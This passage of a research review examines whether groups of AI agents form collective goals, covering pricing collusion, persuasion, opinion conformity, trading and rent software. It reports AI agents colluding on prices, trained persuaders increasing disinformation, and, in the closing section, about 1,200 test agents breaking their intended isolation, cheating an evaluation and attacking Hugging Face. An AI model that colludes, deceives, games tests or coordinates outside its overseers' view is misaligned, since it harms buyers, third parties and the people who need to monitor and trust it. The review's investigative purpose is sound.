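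In trading experiments, Q-learning programs limited their trading nearly as much as a cartel would. But when one program traded more heavily, it earned more and the others didn't react. Programs that ignored the future limited their trading even more. The restraint disappeared when the programs could also learn from orders they hadn't placed, as one would expect if it came from a learning error. With very little random trading, the programs did react, but too weakly to make trading more heavily unprofitable.

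The first of the four checks is whether a goal predicts the response to intervention, and a forced price cut tests this most directly. Calvano and colleagues' programs do best on this check because they punished the cut and then restored the old prices. The language models that matched the cut mostly did not restore prices afterwards. About 77% of the cut remained eight rounds later, whereas sellers pursuing combined profit should have raised their prices again.

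The matching models also do badly on the third check, which compares a model of the group with a model of its parts. The rule "copy your rival's last price" is as simple as the goal "maximise combined profit", and it correctly predicts that a low price will persist. The models' usual price, twice the cost, is also slightly above the price that would maximise combined profit. The comparison is closer for the Q-learning programs, because two sellers that each seek long-run profit and expect punishment would behave much like a pair with a joint goal.

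Re-routing is hard to test with only two sellers, because removing one leaves a monopoly. On the fourth check, the instructions and rewards in these experiments did not include combined profit. But language models are trained on a lot of text about price wars and cartels, and Fish and colleagues think this may have influenced their agents. Two copies of one model could therefore share a tendency to set high prices.

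### More sellers, newcomers and real buyers

Open economies have many different sellers, which usually makes collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to consider long-run profit, while a short-sighted one considered only the near future.

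| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers mostly lowered prices, but a difference in model size didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The price increase with three sellers is surprising, although they took longer to settle on a price. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the cause, so they measured outcomes rather than strategies. That is sensible for estimating harm, but the remedy may depend on the cause. For example, teaching sellers to explore more could correct a learning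 error, but it might also make them better at punishing rivals that cut prices.

Garra tested the effect of a newcomer by adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive level. In seven runs with the ending that had produced high prices, the two original agents' average price fell from $173 to about $133, below the new competitive price of $138. The newcomer both gave buyers another choice and disrupted the agents' expectations, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed. A real newcomer might also rent the same AI as the existing sellers, in which case Keppo and colleagues' result for three similar agents could be a better guide.

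Real companies can also talk to each other. In simulations from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers could exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. In one run, a seller repeatedly tried a higher price and the others followed. In another, the sellers agreed at the start to fix prices. Fish and colleagues cite a similar result from Andon Labs, which gave language models in a simulated vending business other ways to communicate. The models used them to collude. Messages don't always change behaviour, though. When Tran and Yu let traders based on one small model send messages, the traders proposed acting together in about 80% of them, but none punished a trader who didn't cooperate.

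The main pricing experiments use a fixed formula in place of buyers. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to do more of people's shopping, which would make prices easier to compare and should increase the reward for undercutting. But they warn that AI shoppers may misjudge what people want. In a large market, unrelated mistakes would roughly cancel out, but if millions of shoppers used the same biased AI, prices could stop reflecting people's wishes. A developer might also sell companies pricing agents that were particularly good at jointly keeping prices high.

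The formula also prevents sellers from persuading anyone, so these experiments leave out the persuasion half of the network. The joint goal they come closest to producing also differs from throughput. When the two heater makers raise their prices from $147 to $192, they sell about 22% fewer heaters and their revenue rises only about 1%. If the network's pricing AIs learned to collude, its lending and advertising AIs would have to raise demand considerably just to keep the number of heaters sold from falling.

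## Experiments with AI persuaders

In other experiments, AIs write messages for an audience that can respond to them, unlike the formula-driven buyers in the pricing experiments. Some of these AIs developed tendencies that weren't in their instructions, in some cases individually and in others only as a group.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. A model wrote two messages from each real product description, candidate biography or news article, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had explicit instructions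 to stay truthful.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table compares models before and after the second kind of training. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of its contests against the untrained version.

| Arena and model | Contests won after training | Problem | Messages with the problem before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
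| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

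El and Zou's summary makes these changes sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from about 17 to 48 posts per thousand. For sales, it pairs Llama's gain from one training method with the rise in misrepresentation from the other. For elections, it pairs one model's gain with the other model's harms.

Deception also doesn't seem necessary for winning. With the first kind of training, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, yet the model won only 50.1% of its sales contests. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and the two kinds of training with each other, but they didn't train a model on randomly chosen messages. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the change came from competition and how much from training a model on its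 own writing.

The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the characters by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. The researchers didn't run this test for elections or social media, and they acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

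Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains that the study's title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, as a name for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates. He thought that imagining the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one. That describes this experiment well. The models' new direction wasn't in their instructions, but it wasn't emergent, because each trained model acquired its own habits, which an inspector could find by testing that model alone.

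### Operators who know their teammates

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network similar to X with 50 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics.

The researchers tried three levels of coordination. At the lowest level, operators knew only the goal. At the next, they also knew who the other operators were. At the highest, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent ranked the most common proposals and sent them back to the operators. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

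| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between operators in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

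Operators that only knew who their teammates were became about as close-knit as operators that planned together. One operator explained that it wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. Planning still helped to spread the hashtag, but neither planning nor knowing their teammates brought the operators a more varied audience.

In the USC study, someone gave the agents their goal, and only their coordination emerged. The university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), describes campaigns that run without human direction once someone has given the agents their mission. According to Ballon, The Web Conference 2026 accepted the study, and a later version with 500 agents had consistent results.

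Some of the coordination may not have been emergent either. An operator that chose accounts at random would re-share another operator about 18% of the time, since nine of the other 49 agents are operators. Operators given only a shared goal re-shared each other 82% of the time. That goal could explain most of the difference, since agents told to spread the same hashtag have an obvious reason to re-share posts that contain it. The operators may also have been partly following instructions when the rate rose to 96% in the version with known teammates. Orlando and colleagues write in an appendix that this version added "explicit instructions for coordination", although their main text denies giving any such guidelines.

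A larger test suggests that having several accounts isn't persuasive in itself. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, showed groups of 12 agents the same number of one-sided posts from either one account or four. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved opinion 0.06 points more than one did among smaller models, and 0.04 points less among larger ones. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Even the larger models were fairly small, and the topics were limited to rules for online platforms. Still, coordinated operators may gain influence mainly by reaching more people.

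Usman and Williamson found one group effect that nobody had asked for. Agents that saw one another's most popular posts ended up using more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. The effect was tiny, and similar wording didn't mean that the agents agreed. Minority opinions became less likely to survive among the smaller models, but the result for the larger ones was inconclusive.

### A preference that appears only in the group

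The clearest case of a group having a bias that its individual members lack comes from a much simpler game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The agents remembered their last five games but didn't know that they belonged to a group. Even so, whole groups, including groups of 200, came to use the same letter.

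When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of their first games, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. But groups of these agents settled on M more often than on Q.

The preference develops over the first few games. An agent that fails to match its partner usually switches to the partner's letter. If it switches and fails again, it plays M next 85% of the time when its latest partner played M, but plays Q only 45% of the time when that partner played Q. By the third game, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall. Since they also tend to repeat whichever letter succeeds, M's small lead grows until everyone uses it.

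Testing only each agent's first choice would miss this preference, but giving a single agent invented memories of earlier games could reveal it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did something like this with four other models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured a model's choice after every possible memory and used these choices to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched games between real language models, so the group's preference can be predicted from how its members react to each other.

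Flint and colleagues also found that a group can strengthen or reverse its members' preference. For instance, a single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his", though single agents from all four models behaved almost identically.

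Larger groups were more predictable. In one example with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63% of the time in the smallest groups and every time in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tested its AIs in a small group could therefore see apparently random results and miss a preference that would always win in a large one.

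### Could the models have known the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be repeating what their training data contained about such games. They described the game to 14 language models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. The original simulation's code also narrowed an agent's options to the last word that had matched, which Barrie and Törnberg argued made later agreement trivial.

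In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that, from each model's perspective, it was playing with only one partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent also can't predict from the rules of the game which letter will win.

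The reply is more convincing about the groups' preference for M than about their agreement. Familiarity with coordination games could help explain why groups agree on something, but not why they favour M over Q. Training data may still ultimately explain why the models react differently to the two letters, but the preference would still surprise someone who had tested only single agents.

### Groups that recover and groups that don't

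To test how firmly a group holds its convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group already used. Overturning the favoured letter took more of these agents than overturning the other one.

When the researchers started every agent in a Llama-3.1 group on Q, the group switched to M without any outside pressure. A single agent's first choice showed no preference for M, so this switch is the closest these experiments come to a collective goal. It is a very modest goal, though, since nothing outside the game depends on the letter.

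With opinions instead of letters, some groups recover from disturbance and others don't. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly every case, the probability P that an agent would choose the first opinion followed the same formula:

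P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here, m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if 90% of the group holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The majority therefore grows to about 97% and stays there, even though every agent leans toward the first opinion.

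Now suppose h is 0.4. When 90% of the group holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first opinion 17% of the time. That exceeds the 10% who already hold it, so the majority shrinks and eventually reverses. With β at 2, groups can get stuck on the second opinion if h is below about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned because its opinion contradicts its members' own leaning, whether or not that opinion is harmful. Groups could get stuck this way for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the model Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT.

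The researchers also added stubborn agents to groups of 50 and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents changed a group's view on whether gender should depend on self-identification or biological sex, and the group kept its new view after they were removed. On renewable energy, the group went back to supporting it even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

The renewable-energy group passes the recovery test, but its members already strongly leaned that way, so their shared preference explains the result. The other group had no fixed opinion to return to. Its members' conformity could preserve either opinion, depending on what had happened earlier. If the heater association's content AIs behaved like the second group, a short burst of biased posts could change their position for a long time, but we couldn't infer that they had been aiming for it.

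Two other studies fit this account. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) describes neutral agents that drifted towards persistently biased ones, and drifted further when the bias was stronger. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), researchers artificially made each agent more likely to pick one answer. If this added bias was strong enough and the agents' choices weren't too random, the group became sharply aligned. Both outcomes started from a bias that at least some agents already had.

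### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to an experiment can greatly alter what a group does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two heater makers face over advertising. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when the researchers described their character plainly, and 23% of the time when they described the same character more elaborately. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same rewording changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between the agents therefore magnified the effect of the rewording with GPT-5.2, but reduced it with DeepSeek-V3.2.

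Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Describing the characters in prose instead of bullet points noticeably changed how much GPT-5.2 agents interacted with others who shared their views, but made very little difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. The propaganda study, which Ye and another of these researchers also worked on, used a single model, so its results could look quite different with another model or another description of the operators.

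The designer's choices matter even more in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024), where Bossens, Feng and Ong simulate a population of AIs and humans who send each other messages. Small neural networks choose the messages, and an evolutionary algorithm favours the strategies that score best. When the AIs could send messages more often, evolve faster and influence recommendations more, they received 80% to 95% of all views. AIs designed for propaganda typically led half of the simulated humans to adopt an extreme belief, and up to 85% when each human listened to only a few channels. Penalising agents for messages that contradicted their own beliefs made the propaganda up to 8% less effective.

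Bossens and colleagues assigned the AIs these advantages and the propagandists their beliefs. The simulation is useful for comparing how much each advantage matters, but it doesn't test whether AIs would take up propaganda without being asked.

### Persuasion without money

The four checks for a collective goal give quite different results for the main experiments.

| | Does the goal predict the response to intervention? | Does the group re-route? | Does a model of the group beat a model of its parts? | Is the goal absent from the members? |
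|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | no test | no test | no test | no, each trained model has the tendency |
| Orlando and colleagues | no test | no test | no test | no, it is in the operators' instructions |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | yes for Llama-3.1, which moves from Q to M | no test | probably not, since agents' reactions explain the result | yes in first choices, no in later reactions |
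| De Marzo and colleagues | only when members' own leaning is strong | no test | no, a formula for single agents predicts the group | no in groups that recover |

None of these experiments links persuasion to money. El and Zou's simulated customers choose between sales pitches but don't pay for anything, and the winning model doesn't get a bigger advertising budget. The operators on the simulated social network have no budget to win or lose. The pricing experiments don't test the link either, because they leave out persuasion.

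Researchers could test this link in a small network. Several heater makers would each have an AI that writes advertisements, and a lending AI would offer more credit to makers whose sales were rising. The makers could spend the loans on reaching more customers. After the network had settled, the researchers would limit how many advertisements each maker could send and watch whether total sales recovered. They would then repeat the experiment with the amount of credit fixed. If sales recovered only when the lending AI could adjust credit, the recovery would depend on the link between money and persuasion, not just on better advertisements.

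## Deployed systems: trading, pricing and content ranking

Companies have used automated trading, pricing and content ranking for years. These systems produce detailed records and move large sums, but outsiders can rarely experiment on them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010).

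According to the official investigation, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the investigators' finding that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

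This created a feedback loop, because the fund's program counted all trading as volume. If high-frequency traders trade contracts among themselves until volume rises from 50,000 a minute to 100,000, the program's target rises from 4,500 contracts a minute to 9,000, even though no new investor wants to buy. The data company Nanex disputed the program's role, arguing that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, but a later study found that half of the program's orders accepted whatever price was available.

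*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classed the 16 most active short-term accounts as high-frequency traders. On ordinary days, these accounts tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell in the same second that they fell, which suggests that they were quick enough to accept offers that slower traders hadn't yet updated. This pattern didn't change significantly while prices were collapsing. The accounts also never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. So the market could crash without the fastest programs adopting a new goal.

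The crash is best understood as a by-product of a feedback loop, which can push a price a long way without any target. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise, although the fund's program had sold fewer than half of its contracts. If the programs had jointly been aiming for lower prices, the fall should have resumed. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price. Many investors noticing that shares had become cheap is a simpler explanation for this recovery than a collective goal of restoring the earlier price, though that price is a better candidate for such a goal than the crash was.

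E-mini trading volume that day was more than twice the average of the previous three days, so anyone who measured economic throughput by turnover would have rated the day highly.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost. They had no list of stations using the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to rivals. About a fifth of stations showed at least two such changes within four weeks.

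Comparing these stations with the others could mislead, since a station may buy software because its business is already changing. The researchers therefore relied on adoption by other stations of the same brand. If many of them had adopted the software, head office was probably encouraging it for reasons that had little to do with any one station.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarises the results. Adoption raised margins by about 15%, and the increase came from stations with local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be about 3 cents. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues found the same pattern but smaller increases, 9% on average and 28% where both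 of two rivals adopted, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a station that forecasts demand better should gain even if its rival doesn't use the software. Where all the stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Fast matching makes undercutting less attractive, but as in the laboratory experiments, sellers that match cuts don't necessarily restore high prices afterwards. To tell whether the petrol stations did, we would need to know whether margins recovered after something other than the software pushed them down.

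Clark and Ershov also point out that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have been coordinating them, deliberately or not. If they used different software, the high margins would be better evidence of emergent behaviour.

### Landlords that share software

RealPage sells US landlords software that recommends rents. Tenants and governments have accused the company of using competing landlords' private data to keep rents high.

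*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses data on rental buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with pricing software lowered rents more in downturns and raised them more in recoveries, as one would expect if the software only helped them read the market. But as more landlords adopted it, users charged higher rents and left more flats empty. The researchers then compared two models, one in which each landlord maximises its own profit and one in which all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted better for landlords that shared software, but not for landlords that used different software.

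The paper, dated 18 February 2026, estimates that this added $25 a month to the average rent of 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides from the same month give $53, which would be about $2.7 billion, and warn that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion". The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) doesn't add independent support, because it assumes that landlords coordinate and then calculates the cost.

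Empty flats and high rents could have another cause. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol notes that a landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance to let it at a higher rent next month. A landlord can therefore profit from keeping some flats empty, even if they ignore rivals' profits.

Sharing information could also raise rents without any joint aim. Suppose two landlords each have evidence that demand is growing, but it is too weak to persuade either to raise the rent. If software combines their data, both become confident enough to raise it, though neither cares what the other earns. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion.

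US courts have had difficulty deciding which legal standard to apply to algorithmic pricing. Ordinary price-fixing is illegal whatever its effects, but the court in the RealPage case weighed the actual effects on competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that landlords hadn't fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and faced no punishment for departing from its advice. The court also dismissed one of the complaints. A court in a similar case, about the software company Yardi, disagreed about which standard to apply.

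In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and would train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. Other litigation over pricing algorithms continued into 2026, and new laws on such software took effect in California and New York, according to a review by the lawyer Fiona Schaeffer and colleagues (2026).

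### Batteries that hold back power

The best evidence of a joint objective in a working market comes from large batteries in Australia. Their owners buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when demand is high, especially in the evening. Most leave the bidding to software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

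Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, asked whether batteries hold back power to protect other companies' profits. The rules for setting the electricity price are public, so a researcher can recalculate the price everyone would have received if one battery had bid differently. Suppose offering more power would have earned a battery's owner $500 but lowered the price, costing other companies' batteries with the same software $700. An owner interested only in its own profit would offer the power, while someone maximising the combined profit would hold it back.

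In the evening peak, the batteries behaved as if they gave the profits of other companies' batteries running the same software nearly the same weight as their owner's. The effect appeared only when one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity likely to influence the price. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups of similar batteries that used different software. None explained the behaviour as well as the real group.

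This comes close to passing two of the four checks for a collective goal. The joint objective is a better predictor of when batteries will hold back power than a model in which each owner seeks its own profit. It isn't clear that the goal is absent from the members, though, because the same company's software writes all the bids. Someone may have programmed it to consider the combined profit, or it may have learned to hold back power from how prices respond when many of its batteries sell at once. The 30% threshold slightly favours learning, since a programmed objective should presumably operate at any size. Eschenbaum's calculation also holds every other bid fixed, so it doesn't show whether the group would restore high prices if one battery kept undercutting it.

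The estimated cost to consumers is small, about $5.5 million a year, though Australia is adding batteries quickly. The goal is also the opposite of increasing throughput, since it involves selling less electricity when people want it most.

Similar behaviour alone would have been much weaker evidence. In July 2025 Australia began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. Bids from batteries with the same software then became more alike, but the batteries also became better at saving power for times of scarcity. The bids may therefore have become more alike only because the batteries were responding better to the same shortages.

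### What engagement ranking amplifies

Social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or share, because advertisers pay for attention. In 2025 Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit of Twitter's (now X's) ranking algorithm, based on about 800 users in February 2023. They compared the posts the algorithm selected for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%.

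Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones, which made them feel worse about their opponents. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer opposing views.

The anger is probably a by-product of the engagement objective that Twitter chose, since the same ranking would presumably promote calm posts if they held people's attention better. In July 2023 the company began paying some people who posted about politics a share of its advertising revenue, which gave them a financial reason to write more of the posts that the ranking favoured.

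Whether ranking changes what people believe is less clear. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't change significantly. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues showed X users fewer hostile political posts for ten days, and the users' feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment measured spending or policy, so they test only whether ranking changes attitudes, which is half of the link that the finance-persuasion network depends on.

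### When posts move markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost roughly $136 billion within about three minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once people learned that the report was false. Many observers blamed trading programs that scan the news for alarming words, though human traders could also have reacted to the tweet.

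The case shows that a false message can move a large market quickly. It doesn't involve a closed loop, however, because the fall in share prices didn't fund or cause any more false tweets. The motive was apparently political, since a group that supported Syria's government claimed responsibility.

Truth Terminal, a language model that posts on X, attracted money through its posts. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained it partly on his own writing about an obscene internet joke, which it then promoted like a religion. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token based on the joke, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within weeks the token's market value exceeded $1 billion, although this figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens and is far more than buyers paid. Supporters also sent tokens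 to a wallet associated with the AI, so its posts could raise the value of its own holdings. The rising price attracted publicity, which brought the AI's posts more readers.

This loop did close, but people carried out several of its steps. Ayrey reviewed the posts before they appeared, a stranger created the token, and speculators decided to buy it. The model's tendency to write about the joke also came from its training, but nobody seems to have planned for it to lead to a financial asset.

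The loop is more routine on websites filled with AI-written articles. In June 2023 the ratings company NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 well-known brands on such sites, and Google's advertising service had placed more than 90% of the advertisements. Google keeps part of what a brand pays and passes the rest to the site's owner, who can spend it on more articles. One site was publishing about 1,200 articles a day. The brands probably didn't know they were funding these sites, because automated systems choose where each advertisement appears.

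As in the patio-heater example, money buys content and content earns money, but here the content only has to get people to open the page, not persuade them. The owner also wants advertising income from the start, so an ordinary individual goal explains the growth in articles. It would be more interesting to test what happens after brands block these sites. If the same owners open new ones, their pursuit of profit explains the recovery, but a recovery across many owners and advertisers would at least raise the question of whether the network itself was restoring the flow of money.

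### Warnings about similar AIs in finance

Financial authorities have mostly worried about AIs that act alike, rather than about networks of AIs that share a goal. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also considered the possibility that a trading AI could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. That would be a dangerous goal that nobody set, but it would belong to a single AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported that most authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

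An older concern is that AI systems will be too similar. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a few large AI suppliers could come to dominate finance, which would amplify booms and busts. If a hundred lenders use one supplier's model and it overestimates the risk of lending to heater makers, all hundred will cut credit together. This could do serious damage, but a model of a single lender would predict it.

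*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes an adverse scenario in which AIs understand people much better than people understand AIs. In this scenario, which Brunnermeier calls speculative, traders' AIs could learn how a central bank reacts to a crisis and leave the financial system so fragile that the central bank has to cut interest rates or lend to the traders. Brunnermeier thinks AI's advantages for finance will probably outweigh such risks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City included the paper in its August symposium, but the views are those of Brunnermeier, an academic, and not the bank's.

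Brunnermeier's paper gives evidence both for and against AIs coordinating. Similar models make unspoken coordination easier, but a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues found that language models coordinated less than Q-learning programs because their behaviour was more varied and harder to predict. Brunnermeier also warns, citing Dou and colleagues, that AIs could jointly inflate a price and then sell, without communicating or intending to. However, the traders in Dou and colleagues' study earned extra profits by trading less aggressively, which is quite different from inflating a price.

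The paper proposes several changes that would make coordination harder, such as processing orders in batches at random times and requiring firms to use different types of AI. It also recommends keeping a separate market for slower human trading, because a regulator can't safely switch off AI traders if nobody else can take their place.

### Policy changes as experiments

Records alone can't show whether a group would defend a joint objective after a disturbance that never happened. They also may not show whether pooled information or the pursuit of joint profit caused high rents.

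Some policy changes, such as the terms proposed for RealPage, could supply the missing disturbance. Those terms would remove recent private data from the software while leaving the landlords and their buildings unchanged. If pooled information caused the higher rents, those rents should fall towards the rents of comparable buildings that don't use the software. If they stayed high, researchers would have reason to look for another cause, such as a pricing rule that favours joint profit even with public data. Researchers would have to compare both groups over the same months, because a recession could lower rents everywhere.

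In Australia, the most useful test of Eschenbaum's threshold would be a large battery owner switching software suppliers. If the switch cut the first supplier's share from 35% to 25%, its remaining batteries should stop holding back power for one another's benefit. If another supplier's share rose past 30% at the same time, that supplier's batteries should start doing so.

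## Large populations of language-model agents observed in 2026

Records of trading and pricing programs show what the programs did, but seldom why. Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, so when many of them interact, investigators can also read the reasons they gave. In 2026 this became possible for groups much larger than those in the laboratory experiments.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

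In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' computer-security skills by giving tens of thousands of agents a task each. It intended the agents to have no contact with one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They were trying to cheat the test, and about 700 of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to look for information that might help.

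Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the group of agents. They had access to nearly all the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR, the main message board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

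The agents soon took on different roles. The board's founder had used up much of the budget that determined how long it could run. When another agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget, the founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This successor, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through others.

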